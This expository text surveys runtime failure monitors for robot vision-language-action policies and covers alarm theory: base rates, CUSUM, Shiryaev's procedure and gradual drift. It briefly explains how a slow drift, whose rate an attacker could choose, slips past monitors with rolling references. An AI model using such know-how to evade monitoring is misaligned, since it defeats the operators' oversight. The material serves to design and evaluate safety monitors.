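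Suppose the rest of the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres. A new plan of 10, 13 and 16 differs from it by 1 centimetre on average and spans 6 centimetres, so its score is 1 divided by 6, or 0.17. A new plan of 7, 5 and 3 reverses direction, differs by 7 centimetres on average and spans 4, so its score is 1.75. If the threshold were 1 and every later plan differed this much, the smoothed score would cross the threshold at the eighth plan, a delay of four seconds for a robot that plans twice a second. Less smoothing would shorten the delay but could cause false alarms, because a healthy policy sometimes changes its plan too, for example when two cups are equally good to pick up first.

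An older method, STAC, has the network sample many plans at each step and compares their distributions. Gu and colleagues found that sampling ten plans instead of one made the VLA π0 take 1.5 times as long and its variant π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. The single-plan score needs no extra samples. Seligmann and colleagues tested both methods on six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, and the single-plan score had the higher average precision in nine of the twelve combinations. Average precision is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. In simulation, STAC was nearly perfect with X-VLA, but with π0.5 it reached only 0.45, against 0.75 for the single-plan score.

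### Adding a check on features

A policy can produce smooth, consistent plans in a situation it cannot handle. The other half of VLA-FAIL therefore measures the Mahalanobis distance between the network's last-layer features and those it produced on its training data. VLAs build each plan from random noise, which changes the features even when the scene stays the same, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample. It also keeps a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk, because features for the next action differ from those for an action a second later. The score is the largest distance at any position.

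The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The plan check was better at catching fast, jerky movements, while the feature check tended to catch robots that kept retrying an action or fell back on default movements unrelated to the scene. On the six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each policy, the combined detector's average precision was 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5.

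Combining the feature and plan checks beat the plan check alone in four of the twelve cases, tied in three and lost in five. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination works reliably across tasks, but their results support this less clearly than the wording suggests. On a kitchen task with π0.5, the plan check scored 0.99 alone, the feature check 0.62, and the two together 0.74. The combined detector raises an alarm when either check does, so it includes the false alarms of both. However, it often raised its alarms earlier, and a designer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect may still prefer it.

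Together, the two checks added 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. Neither needs recordings of failures, but the feature check needs the policy's training data and about an hour of preparation.

### Learning from failed attempts

The difference between unfamiliarity and failure matters especially for a VLA, which is meant to attempt new tasks. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how often the two differ by running a VLA called OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulation under seven kinds of shift, including changes to the lighting, camera position and wording of the instruction. The robot succeeded in 751 runs, all of which a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have stopped. Its failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the objects had moved to 77.5% when the camera had moved.

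The detector in *SAFE* learns the difference from examples of both outcomes. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads a larger network's internal activations. At each step *t*, a two-layer network *g* turns the VLA's last-layer features *eₜ* into one number. The sigmoid function *σ* squeezes this number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results:

*sₜ* = *σ*(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*eₜ*))

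Training raises the total for failed attempts and lowers it for successful ones. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Either version trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs on simulated tasks and one on a real Franka arm, and left some tasks out of the detector's training. On the held-out simulated tasks, the detector's AUROC averaged 78%. AUROC here is the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one. The best alternative, a nearest-neighbour distance that also used recorded failures, reached 74%, and the confidence the VLA assigned to its actions reached 54–62%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the features, and the learned detector added a few points.

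The simulator for one benchmark, LIBERO, stops an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest.

### When a failure begins

In SAFE's training data, an entire attempt is labelled a failure even if the robot worked normally for most of it. The detector therefore learns partly from mislabelled steps, and its scores may rise too early or too late. Three studies from 2026 try to correct this.

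Ma and colleagues first trained a failure detector on automatic labels, computed from how much successive actions disagreed and how large they were. They then had people mark when each failure began in the attempts on which the detector was least certain, equal to 15% of the attempts on three training tasks. On seven other tasks with π0, the method distinguished failing steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 91%, compared with 77% for SAFE's detector and 78% when the same number of attempts was chosen at random for labelling. With OpenVLA, the method did no better than SAFE.

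No human marks are needed in Park, Li and colleagues' *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). Training requires only that the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one by some margin. A second rule finds the sharpest rise in a failed attempt and requires higher average scores after it than before. The resulting alarms came close to the moments that people had marked. Park and colleagues report up to 11.7 points more balanced accuracy than the best earlier classifier. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes.)

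Both methods improve the detector's estimate of when the robot is failing, but a robot that must stop in time needs an alarm before it fails. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their probe, VLA-TuG, on the steps before each failure and discarded those after it. They counted a detection only if it came no later than the failure, and averaged the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that stopped randomly chosen attempts at the start would score 20% on this measure.

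The tests used tasks in simulation and on a real robot. On entire skills that were absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39% and the better SAFE detector scored 30%. The two scored about the same when the new tasks were more like the training tasks. On a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 48% on familiar tasks but only 26% on a new one, barely better than chance. A language model labelled the moments of failure, so labelling errors may account for some of the misses.

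### Reading how far the task has progressed

A detector can also learn from successful attempts alone, as Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues show in *Progress Probes P²* (2026). They label each step *t* of an attempt that lasts *T* steps with the fraction of the task remaining, 1 − *t*/*T*, and fit a linear function that estimates this fraction from the VLA's activations. During operation, the monitor compares the estimate *r̂ₜ* with the fraction that should remain if the attempt takes the average time *T̄*:

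*sₜ* = *r̂ₜ* − (1 − *t*/*T̄*)

Suppose successful attempts take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 75% remains, the score is 0.35, so the robot is well behind. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

Bhardwaj and colleagues mainly compared the probe with Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that judges progress from video. On 600 simulated attempts with π0.5, the probe's AUROC was 90.9%. Robometer scored 77.9% as supplied and 92.2% after they trained it further on successes and failures from the same tasks. Robometer took 550 milliseconds per judgement, while the probe took 0.026 milliseconds, about 21,000 times less. An external model that slow can't check every plan of a robot that produces several each second. Park and colleagues likewise report that their detector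 ran over 2,000 times faster than a vision-language monitor and was 13 points more accurate.

The probe's weakness is that it catches failures late. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through an attempt, 19% by halfway, and 64% by the end. The retrained Robometer had caught 34% by halfway. Part of the probe's score also depends on elapsed time, so once an attempt outlasts the average success, the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate stays the same. This helps to catch a stuck robot, but only after the usual time for the task has passed.

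On a real Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe identified failing steps with an average AUROC of 78% across six tasks, the highest of any method. However, the six individual results average only 72%, while those of an older feature-based detector average 76%. The probe scored 26% on pouring coffee beans, far worse than chance, but 84% in a separate test with that task left out of its training. With only 20 attempts per task, the ranking of methods on real hardware is uncertain.

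### A threshold that changes during the attempt

Scores can change as a task proceeds even when nothing is wrong. SAFE's running total, for example, can only grow. A constant threshold would be too high at the start or too low at the end, so several of these studies use a conformal band, which sets a threshold for each moment and is calibrated on successful attempts.

To build one, an engineer computes the mean score *μₜ* and its typical spread *wₜ* at each step from some successful attempts. For each of *n* other successful attempts, the engineer then finds the largest excess over the mean at any step, measured in units of the spread:

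*m* = maxₜ (*sₜ* − *μₜ*) / *wₜ*

For an acceptable false alarm rate *α*, the engineer sorts the *n* values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This value is *k*, and the threshold at step *t* is *μₜ* + *k wₜ*.

Suppose nine successful attempts have largest excesses of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1, and the acceptable rate is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *k* is the eighth value, 2.0.

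| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of successful attempts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Spread | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Threshold | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Scores of a new attempt | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The new attempt triggers an alarm in the middle, where its score of 0.55 exceeds the threshold of 0.50. A constant threshold of 0.70 would have missed it, and one of 0.50 would have flagged many successful attempts near their end.

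If new successful attempts resemble the calibration attempts, at most 20% of them will cross the band at any point. (Formally, the attempts must be exchangeable, so their order carries no information.) This rate is per attempt, so a robot that completes 100 tasks a day with a 5% band could interrupt a person five times a day. A stricter band needs more calibration data, with at least 99 successful attempts required for a 1% rate. The guarantee covers only successful attempts, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

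The false alarm rate can be much higher when counted over a whole attempt than at a single moment. VLA-Scope uses a constant threshold with no such guarantee. After 60 actions, 12.5% of the attempts that would go on to succeed were above the threshold, but 50.7% had crossed it by then. Stopping the robot at the first crossing would therefore interrupt about half of its successful attempts.

Seligmann and colleagues also use a constant threshold, though they calibrate it on recorded attempts. A separate threshold for each step suits tasks that always take about the same time, but some of their tasks varied in duration.

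### What happens on new tasks

The guarantee does not cover tasks missing from the calibration data. When Gu and colleagues calibrated their bands on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three. None of the other detectors they tested met the target consistently either.

The scores themselves hold up better, at least in simulation:

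| Study | What the detector learned from | Tasks held back | AUROC on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Successes and failures | 3 of 10 and 1 of 4 in simulation, 3 of 13 on a real arm | 78% in simulation, at most 64% on the real arm |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Successes only | 3 of 6 | 90% in simulation; 81% for single steps on a real arm |
| Ma and colleagues | Automatic labels and a few human ones | 7 of 10, in simulation | 67–91% for single steps, depending on the VLA |
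| Zhu and colleagues | Successes and failures under seven known shifts | 1 of 10 at a time, in simulation | 85% after 60 actions |

The rows use different policies and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The "new" tasks were usually new only to the detector. The VLAs in the LIBERO tests had already trained on that benchmark, and Bhardwaj and colleagues trained theirs on all the tasks before holding some back from the probe. A robot in service will sometimes meet a task that is new to both the policy and the detector. Gu and colleagues' real-arm test is closer to that case, since they did not train the VLA further for its 13 tasks, and it gave the lowest figure in the table. They suspect that the failures were too varied to share a pattern in the features.

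To make the guarantee more useful, Podolinsky and colleagues used a calibration method called Learn then Test. It looks for a threshold that meets two targets with 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold qualifies, it returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials with different divisions of the tasks, depending on the target. Whenever the method did return a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks. A standard conformal method always returned a threshold, but met the false-alarm target in only 57–71% of trials.

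On new tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 40–86% of the trials with a certified threshold (86% is six trials out of seven), compared with 0–21% for the conformal methods. The targets were loose, allowing false alarms in 10–50% of successful attempts. Certified thresholds are an improvement, but no method in these studies guarantees a false-alarm rate on an unfamiliar task. Failure to certify a threshold is still useful, because it shows the designer before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

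Controlling both the detection rate and the false alarm rate also sets a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. If half of all attempts fail, and a detector catches at least 50% of failures and flags at most 20% of successes, at least 71% of its alarms will be real. If only 5% of attempts fail, that minimum drops to 12%.

### Coherent and wrong

An agent's signals can agree with one another and still be wrong about the world, which is the main objection to all these internal checks. Zhu and colleagues saw OpenVLA issue lifting commands as if it had grasped an object, when the object was not in the gripper. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

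When Ma and colleagues trained a detector only on the automatic labels, which mark inconsistent or large actions as signs of failure, it reached an AUROC of 71–74% with π0-FAST, which often fails by swinging its arm about. With π0 the AUROC was only 34–42%, meaning the detector tended to score failing steps lower than normal ones. π0 commonly fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and those repeated plans probably looked more orderly than successful work.

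A measure of progress can detect when a robot repeats itself or stands still, because time passes while the task does not advance. It is less likely to detect when a robot misses an object but makes the lifting motion anyway. The probe estimates progress from the activations of the same network that issued the lifting commands, so if those activations represent the object as held, the estimate will probably still rise.

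Detecting that error requires evidence from outside the network. A sensor that measures the gap between the gripper's fingers could show that they had closed on nothing, and a prediction check could show that the object had not risen with the arm. Both checks need little computation, but the designer must anticipate the failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of spilled coffee beans, where the robot's actions may be normal and the evidence covers only a small part of the image. A scale under the bowl would detect the spill, but few robots have a sensor for every task.

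A robot that neatly carries out the wrong instruction may produce no physical contradiction to measure. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that compares the scene with the instruction. This check is the most independent but also the slowest, and its advantage is still unproven. On the coffee-bean task, Robometer's AUROC for progress was 66% before further training and 53% after.

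## Turning scores into alarms: false alarms and accumulated evidence

Suppose a drone computes ten anomaly scores a second and raises an alarm whenever one exceeds a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames. The drone will raise 36 false alarms an hour. If a real event occurs once every 1,000 hours, that is 36,000 false alarms for every real event.

### Rare events and the base rate

Computer security met this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day. Two break-ins occur daily and each affects ten records, so the base rate *r*, the share of records that belong to a break-in, is 20 in a million. If the system flags a share *d* of break-in records and a share *q* of harmless ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

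P(real | alarm) = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

| Break-in records flagged (*d*) | Harmless records flagged (*q*) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The share of alarms that are real changes little if the system misses 30% of the break-in records, but nearly every alarm is false once it flags a hundred times as many harmless records. The absence of an alarm can also look more reassuring than it is. Break-ins are so rare that almost every unflagged record would be harmless even if the system flagged nothing.

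Axelsson had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. For even half of the drone's alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million frames, and it would have to catch every real event.

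*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting before responding. Waiting is useful for an agent's monitor if it collects more evidence in the meantime.

### Setting the threshold

Most designers set a threshold from a quantile of nominal scores. To flag 0.1% of nominal frames, an engineer scores 100,000 of them and places the threshold at about the hundredth-highest score. This method works for any score and needs no examples of failure.

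Setting the threshold directly from nominal scores becomes impractical for very low false-alarm rates. A threshold that only one nominal frame in 36 million exceeds requires at least 36 million scores, or 1,000 hours of flight. Even if none of them exceeded the threshold, the true rate could be three times the target, since a rate that high would still produce no false alarm in about 5% of such trials. The engineer could instead fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be 5.43 standard deviations above the mean. But few nominal scores lie far enough out to check the curve there, and a small error in its shape can change the false-alarm rate by orders of magnitude.

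AUROC, the usual benchmark measure, hides the problem because it gives weight to every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all normal frames. Consider two imaginary detectors:

- Detector A gives 90% of anomalous frames higher scores than any normal frame, and the rest lower scores than any normal frame.
- Detector B gives 10% of normal frames higher scores than any anomalous frame, and the rest lower scores than any anomalous frame.

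Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 90%. Detector A can catch 90% of anomalous frames with no false alarms. Detector B catches none until its threshold is low enough to flag 10% of normal frames, which means 3,600 false alarms an hour.

Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. Suppose normal and anomalous scores both follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the AUROC is 95%. The anomalous scores are then 2.33 higher on average. A threshold that allows 36 false alarms an hour catches 22% of anomalous frames, while one that allows a single false alarm in 1,000 hours catches about 0.1%. AUROC also does not reflect how often events occur or how many scores the agent computes. A designer therefore needs to know how many false alarms the detector raises per hour of operation, and the detection delay at that threshold.

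### Adding up weak evidence

A lasting change affects many scores, so a monitor can combine evidence from all of them, even if no single score would justify an alarm. The standard method is the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced for quality control.

Let *f*₀ be the probability density of the scores during normal operation and *f*₁ their density after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of a score *x* is:

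ℓ(*x*) = ln(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ(*x*) is positive if the score *x* is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. If scores are independent, their joint likelihood is the product of their individual likelihoods. To compare the hypothesis that the change began at observation *k* with the hypothesis that nothing has changed, the monitor divides the joint likelihood under the first hypothesis by the joint likelihood under the second. The factors before *k* cancel, and the logarithm of the remaining ratio is ℓ(*xₖ*) + … + ℓ(*xₙ*).

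The monitor doesn't know *k*, so it uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. It need not try every starting point. The best one so far either remains the best or has produced a negative sum, in which case the monitor starts again from zero. This gives the CUSUM statistic:

*Wₙ* = max(0, *Wₙ₋₁* + ℓ(*xₙ*))

The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. It stores one number and does one addition per score, so the computation is negligible.

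Suppose the scores follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and change to N(0.75, 1). The log-likelihood ratio works out as ℓ(*x*) = 0.75*x* − 0.281. Six scores after the change might produce these values:

| Score *x* | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ(*x*) | 0.02 | −1.11 | 0.39 | 0.92 | −0.13 | 0.77 |
| *W* | 0.02 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.95 |

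None of these scores would be unusual in normal operation, but *W* is already rising. After the change, it gains 0.281 per observation on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence one observation provides. Before the change, the average of ℓ(*x*) is −0.281, which keeps *W* near zero.

### What fewer false alarms cost in delay

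*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that a CUSUM threshold of *b* guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least *eᵇ* observations. The average detection delay is roughly *b* / *D*, since *W* rises by an average of *D* per observation after the change. For a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 observations, the threshold is ln 1000 = 6.9 and the delay is about 6.9 / 0.281, or 25 observations.

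A rule that judges each observation alone needs a threshold of 3.09, which a normal score exceeds once in 1,000 observations. After the change, a score exceeds it with a probability of 0.96%, so the average wait is 104 observations. The gap between the two rules widens quickly as the designer allows fewer false alarms. At ten scores a second:

| Mean time to false alarm | Threshold for one score | Average delay | CUSUM threshold | Approximate average delay |
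|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scores (100 seconds) | 3.09 | 104 scores (10 seconds) | 6.9 | 25 scores (2.5 seconds) |
| 36,000 scores (1 hour) | 4.03 | 1,900 scores (3 minutes) | 10.5 | 37 scores (3.7 seconds) |
| 36 million scores (1,000 hours) | 5.43 | 700,000 scores (20 hours) | 17.4 | 62 scores (6.2 seconds) |

CUSUM's detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about eight observations, or 0.8 seconds, to the delay. When false alarms are rare enough, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate can achieve a shorter delay, to first order.

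The comparison slightly understates CUSUM's advantage, because *eᵇ* is only the minimum mean time to false alarm. In this example, a finer approximation gives a mean of about 8,500 observations at a threshold of 6.9. Lowering the threshold to about 4.8 would reduce that mean to 1,000 and cut the average detection delay to about 17 observations.

This delay may still be too long for an agent with a deadline. The drone flying towards an undetected tree had 2.5 seconds, or 25 scores, to raise an alarm. If the missed tree shifts the score by 0.75 standard deviations, those scores provide about 7 units of evidence on average. By the same first-order estimate, a CUSUM fast enough for this would raise a false alarm about every two minutes. A 2.5-second delay with 1,000 hours between false alarms requires a score that shifts by about 1.2 standard deviations. Because *D* is half the square of the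 shift in this example, a modest increase in the shift shortens the delay considerably. These figures are averages, so an agent that must nearly always get a warning before a fixed deadline needs more margin.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a plot of a single simulated run. The mean moved from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see in the raw data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 observations after the change, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

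### What CUSUM and Shiryaev's procedure optimise

CUSUM makes no assumption about when the change will occur. It has the smallest worst-case average delay of all rules with at least a given mean time to false alarm, where the worst case covers every possible time of change and every possible history of scores before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee interpret this as an adversary watching the scores and picking the worst moment for the change. For CUSUM, that moment is when *W* is zero, because the statistic then has furthest to climb. Most faults don't start at the worst moment, so the average delay will usually be somewhat shorter.

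The mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the time of the change as random. In his version, the change has the same probability *ρ* of occurring at each step, and the monitor computes the probability *p* that it has already occurred. Before each new score, the monitor allows for a change at that step:

*p̃* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*

It then updates the probability with the likelihood ratio *L* = *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*):

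new *p* = *p̃L* / (*p̃L* + 1 − *p̃*)

Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *p* is 20%, so *p̃* is 20.8%. With the same two distributions as before, a score of 1.6 has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises *p* to about 40%. A score of −1.1 would instead lower *p* to 8%. The monitor raises an alarm when *p* reaches a threshold *A*. The probability that the alarm comes before the change is then at most 1 − *A*, and this rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm.

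Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation with *ρ* at 1%. The average delay was 7 observations when 12% of alarms were false, 14 when 0.56% were, and 28 when 0.00056% were. Making false alarms about 20,000 times less likely only quadrupled the delay.

Shiryaev's procedure addresses the base-rate problem by including the base rate in its formula. If the drone's events occur once in 36 million frames, the designer sets *ρ* to that value and *A* to 50%, and at most half of the alarms will be false. The evidence must then overcome initial odds of about 36 million to one, which takes about 62 observations, roughly as many as the CUSUM set for 1,000 hours needs. But the designer has to know how often changes occur, and *ρ* is a guess for failures that nobody has seen yet. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids the guess by letting *ρ* shrink to zero. Like CUSUM, it then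 controls the mean time to false alarm instead of the share of alarms that are false.

### A test on camera images

The examples so far assume that the designer knows both distributions. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) applied CUSUM to camera images without that knowledge. They simulated a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 90–100 kilometres per hour and uses a neural network to estimate its distance to the vehicle from each image. They had trained the network only on images with light rain. In one run with heavier rain, the network's error grew to almost 9 metres and the car hit the vehicle, although the simulated rain changed only the images, not the road surface.

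One of their monitors uses an autoencoder to rebuild each image ten times with small random variations. For each version, it computes a p-value, the fraction of 2,040 nominal calibration images with a reconstruction error at least as large. It combines the ten p-values into a conformal test martingale, a number that is large only when many of them are small. CUSUM takes the logarithm of this number, subtracts a constant, and adds the result to a running sum. The constant, like the 0.281 in the earlier example, keeps the sum from growing during normal driving.

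Across 200 runs, 92 of them with rain beyond the training range, this monitor and three variants had average delays of less than 20 frames, or one second, and very few false alarms. (Two of the variants used a sliding window of images instead of CUSUM.) However, Cai and Koutsoukos had searched for settings that kept the delay under 25 frames and false alarms below two, apparently on the same runs.

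The experiment also included too little normal driving to measure a low false-alarm rate. A run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 runs without heavy rain add up to roughly 13 minutes, and a single false alarm in that time would mean a rate of almost five an hour. In one normal run, the autoencoder could not rebuild a speed-limit sign accurately, and the evidence rose until the car had passed it, which shows that harmless objects can also affect several frames in a row.

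### When the distributions are wrong

A CUSUM designed for one shift can miss a real shift less than half that size, because its average step is then negative and the statistic keeps falling back to zero. In the example designed for a shift of 0.75, the monitor subtracts 0.281 from 0.75*x* at each step, so a real shift of 0.3 gives a negative average step of 0.225 − 0.281. With a threshold of 6.9, the same monitor detects a shift of 2 after about six observations, compared with between three and four for a CUSUM designed for that shift. Designing for the smallest shift that matters is therefore safer, though it makes the response to large shifts somewhat slower.

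Xie and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the dependence on a known shift:

- The generalised likelihood ratio method tries every possible size of shift as well as every starting point, and uses the combination that fits best. It usually has no simple update rule, so engineers restrict it to a window of recent scores.
- The mixture method averages over possible sizes, with weights that the designer chooses. It usually needs a window too.
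- An exponentially weighted moving average, the kind of running average that Seligmann and colleagues used to smooth disagreements between a robot's plans, needs no model of either distribution.

For common families of distributions, the likelihood-ratio and mixture methods detect a shift as quickly, to first order, as a CUSUM designed for the true shift, when false alarms are rare enough. The window must be long enough to hold the evidence for a small shift, so reducing false alarms requires a longer window and therefore more memory and computation. A compromise that needs less of both is to run a few CUSUMs at once, each designed for a different size of shift.

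Errors in *f*₀ may do more damage, although the theory usually treats it as known because engineers have plenty of normal data. A CUSUM for a shift of 0.75 with a threshold of 17.4 should run at least 1,000 hours between false alarms. If normal scores in service average 0.2 instead of 0, perhaps because the nominal data came from a slightly newer camera, it would raise one about every two hours. An engineer should therefore check the false-alarm rate on long recordings from the agent's actual operation before relying on the formula.

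### Frames that repeat one another

CUSUM's simple form assumes that scores are independent, but successive camera frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose a harmless shadow gives ten frames in a row a score of 2. Each frame adds 1.22 to the statistic, so the total rises by 12.2 and passes the threshold of 6.9. If the frames are near copies, the monitor has counted one piece of evidence ten times.

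The theoretical remedy is to replace each score's density with one conditional on the earlier scores. In practice, the monitor predicts each score from earlier ones and adds up the evidence in the prediction errors. This avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly, but the evidence that remains can be small. If each score's deviation from the mean is 90% of the previous one plus random noise, a lasting shift of 0.75 provides only a nineteenth as much evidence per frame as it would with independent frames. At ten frames a second, the first-order delay at a threshold of 6.9 rises from 25 frames to about 470, or from 2.5 seconds to 47.

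Engineers can also add only scores that are spaced apart in time, or keep them all and set the threshold from whole recordings, so that the measured false-alarm rate already reflects the correlation. Cai and Koutsoukos found that the correlation in their simulation became weak after nine frames, just under half a second, and used this to choose the length of the sliding window. The correlation would probably last longer on a straight, empty road, so a spacing that suits a city may be too short for a motorway.

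### Brief events

CUSUM will probably miss an event that ends before the monitor has gathered enough evidence. A bird that crosses the camera's view in half a second affects five frames. It would have to raise every score by about 2.6 standard deviations to provide 17.4 units of evidence in that time. A shift of 0.75 for five frames adds only 1.4 units on average, after which the statistic falls back towards zero.

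A threshold on single observations, called a Shewhart chart, is the better tool here. As Xie and colleagues explain, it maximises the probability of an alarm at the observation where the change occurs, for a given false-alarm rate. The usual compromise is to run both rules, with a high threshold on single scores for large, sudden changes and a CUSUM for smaller, lasting ones. If each rule raises a false alarm once in 2,000 hours, the pair will raise about one in 1,000 hours.

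No alarm rule can detect an event that is both brief and faint without raising many false alarms, because the scores contain too little evidence of it. The designer would need a score that responds more strongly to such events, or a second sensor that gives independent evidence.

### Several monitors at once

False alarms add up in the same way when an agent runs several monitors. Five independent monitors that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours together raise one every 200 hours. To restore the original rate, the designer can add ln 5 = 1.6 to each CUSUM threshold, which delays detection by only about six observations when the shift is 0.75. Requiring two monitors to agree also reduces false alarms, but the agent then misses any event that affects only one of them.

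Combining the evidence before applying a threshold may work better. If a change shifts all five scores, a single CUSUM that adds their log-likelihood ratios gains evidence five times as fast. But if the change affects only one score, the other four subtract 0.281 each at every step, and the total falls. Researchers have therefore proposed running a separate CUSUM for each score and adding the results. Since no CUSUM can fall below zero, the four unaffected ones can't cancel the evidence in the fifth, although their random fluctuations still require a higher threshold.

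The same calculation applies to the workload of the people who answer the alarms. If one remote operator supervises 1,000 drones, each with a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 flying hours, the operator will receive about one false alarm per hour when the whole fleet is in the air. Reducing that to one per eight-hour workday means adding ln 8 ≈ 2.1 to every drone's threshold, so each drone will take about seven more observations to detect a shift of 0.75.

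## Detecting gradual drift without absorbing it

A fault that develops slowly gives a monitor plenty of time to detect it, but changes very little between observations. Suppose a delivery drone's actuators wear out over thousands of flights. After each flight, the monitor records the average error of the drone's motion predictions, scaled so that nominal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Wear raises the mean by 0.001 per flight. After 3,000 flights, the mean is three standard deviations above its nominal value, even though the change due to wear from one flight to the next was always too small to notice.

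A monitor detects gradual drift only if its reference changes more slowly than the scores. But many designers let the reference follow recent data so that aging cameras, changing seasons and replaced parts don't trigger alarms.

### How a rolling reference absorbs drift

A simple rolling reference is a running average *m*. After each flight with score *x*, the monitor moves the average 1% of the way towards the new score:

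*m* ← *m* + 0.01(*x* − *m*)

The monitor measures the gap between the current score and *m*. Ignoring random variation, the update removes 1% of the gap each time and wear adds 0.001, so the gap stops growing when 1% of it equals 0.001, which happens at 0.1:

| Flights since wear began | True shift | Gap from the rolling reference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 0.10 |

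If the monitor raises an alarm at a gap of 0.5, this drift will never trigger one. The reference data are on average 100 flights old, so the gap stays at 100 flights' worth of wear, or 0.1, however long the wear continues. This problem is called reference contamination. Excluding suspicious scores from the reference doesn't prevent it, because no single score looks suspicious. Adding up evidence with a CUSUM doesn't help either if the CUSUM is designed for a shift of 0.75, because a gap of 0.1 is too small to make its total grow.

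Reducing the update weight to 0.001 would let the gap grow towards 1, passing 0.5 after about 700 flights. But drift a tenth as fast would still go undetected. For any weight, sufficiently slow drift stays below the threshold, and an attacker could choose such a rate.

### Fixed, rolling and paired references

A fixed reference never absorbs drift. The gap from the reference equals the true shift, so the gap reaches 0.5 after 500 flights. But the gap also includes every harmless change in full. If engineers fit new propellers that fly equally well but raise the score by 1, the monitor will raise alarms until a person investigates and records a new reference.

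A designer can pair the two by keeping a fixed reference and a rolling one and comparing each score with both:

| Reference | After 3,000 flights of wear | After a harmless jump of 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Gap of 3 | Gap of 1 until someone replaces the reference | Repeated false alarms after harmless changes |
| Rolling | Gap of 0.1 | Gap falls from 1 to 0.1 in about 230 flights | Absorbs slow, harmful drift |
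| Paired | Gap of 3 from the fixed reference, 0.1 from the rolling one | Gap of 1 from both, then only from the fixed one | Doesn't show whether a change is harmful |

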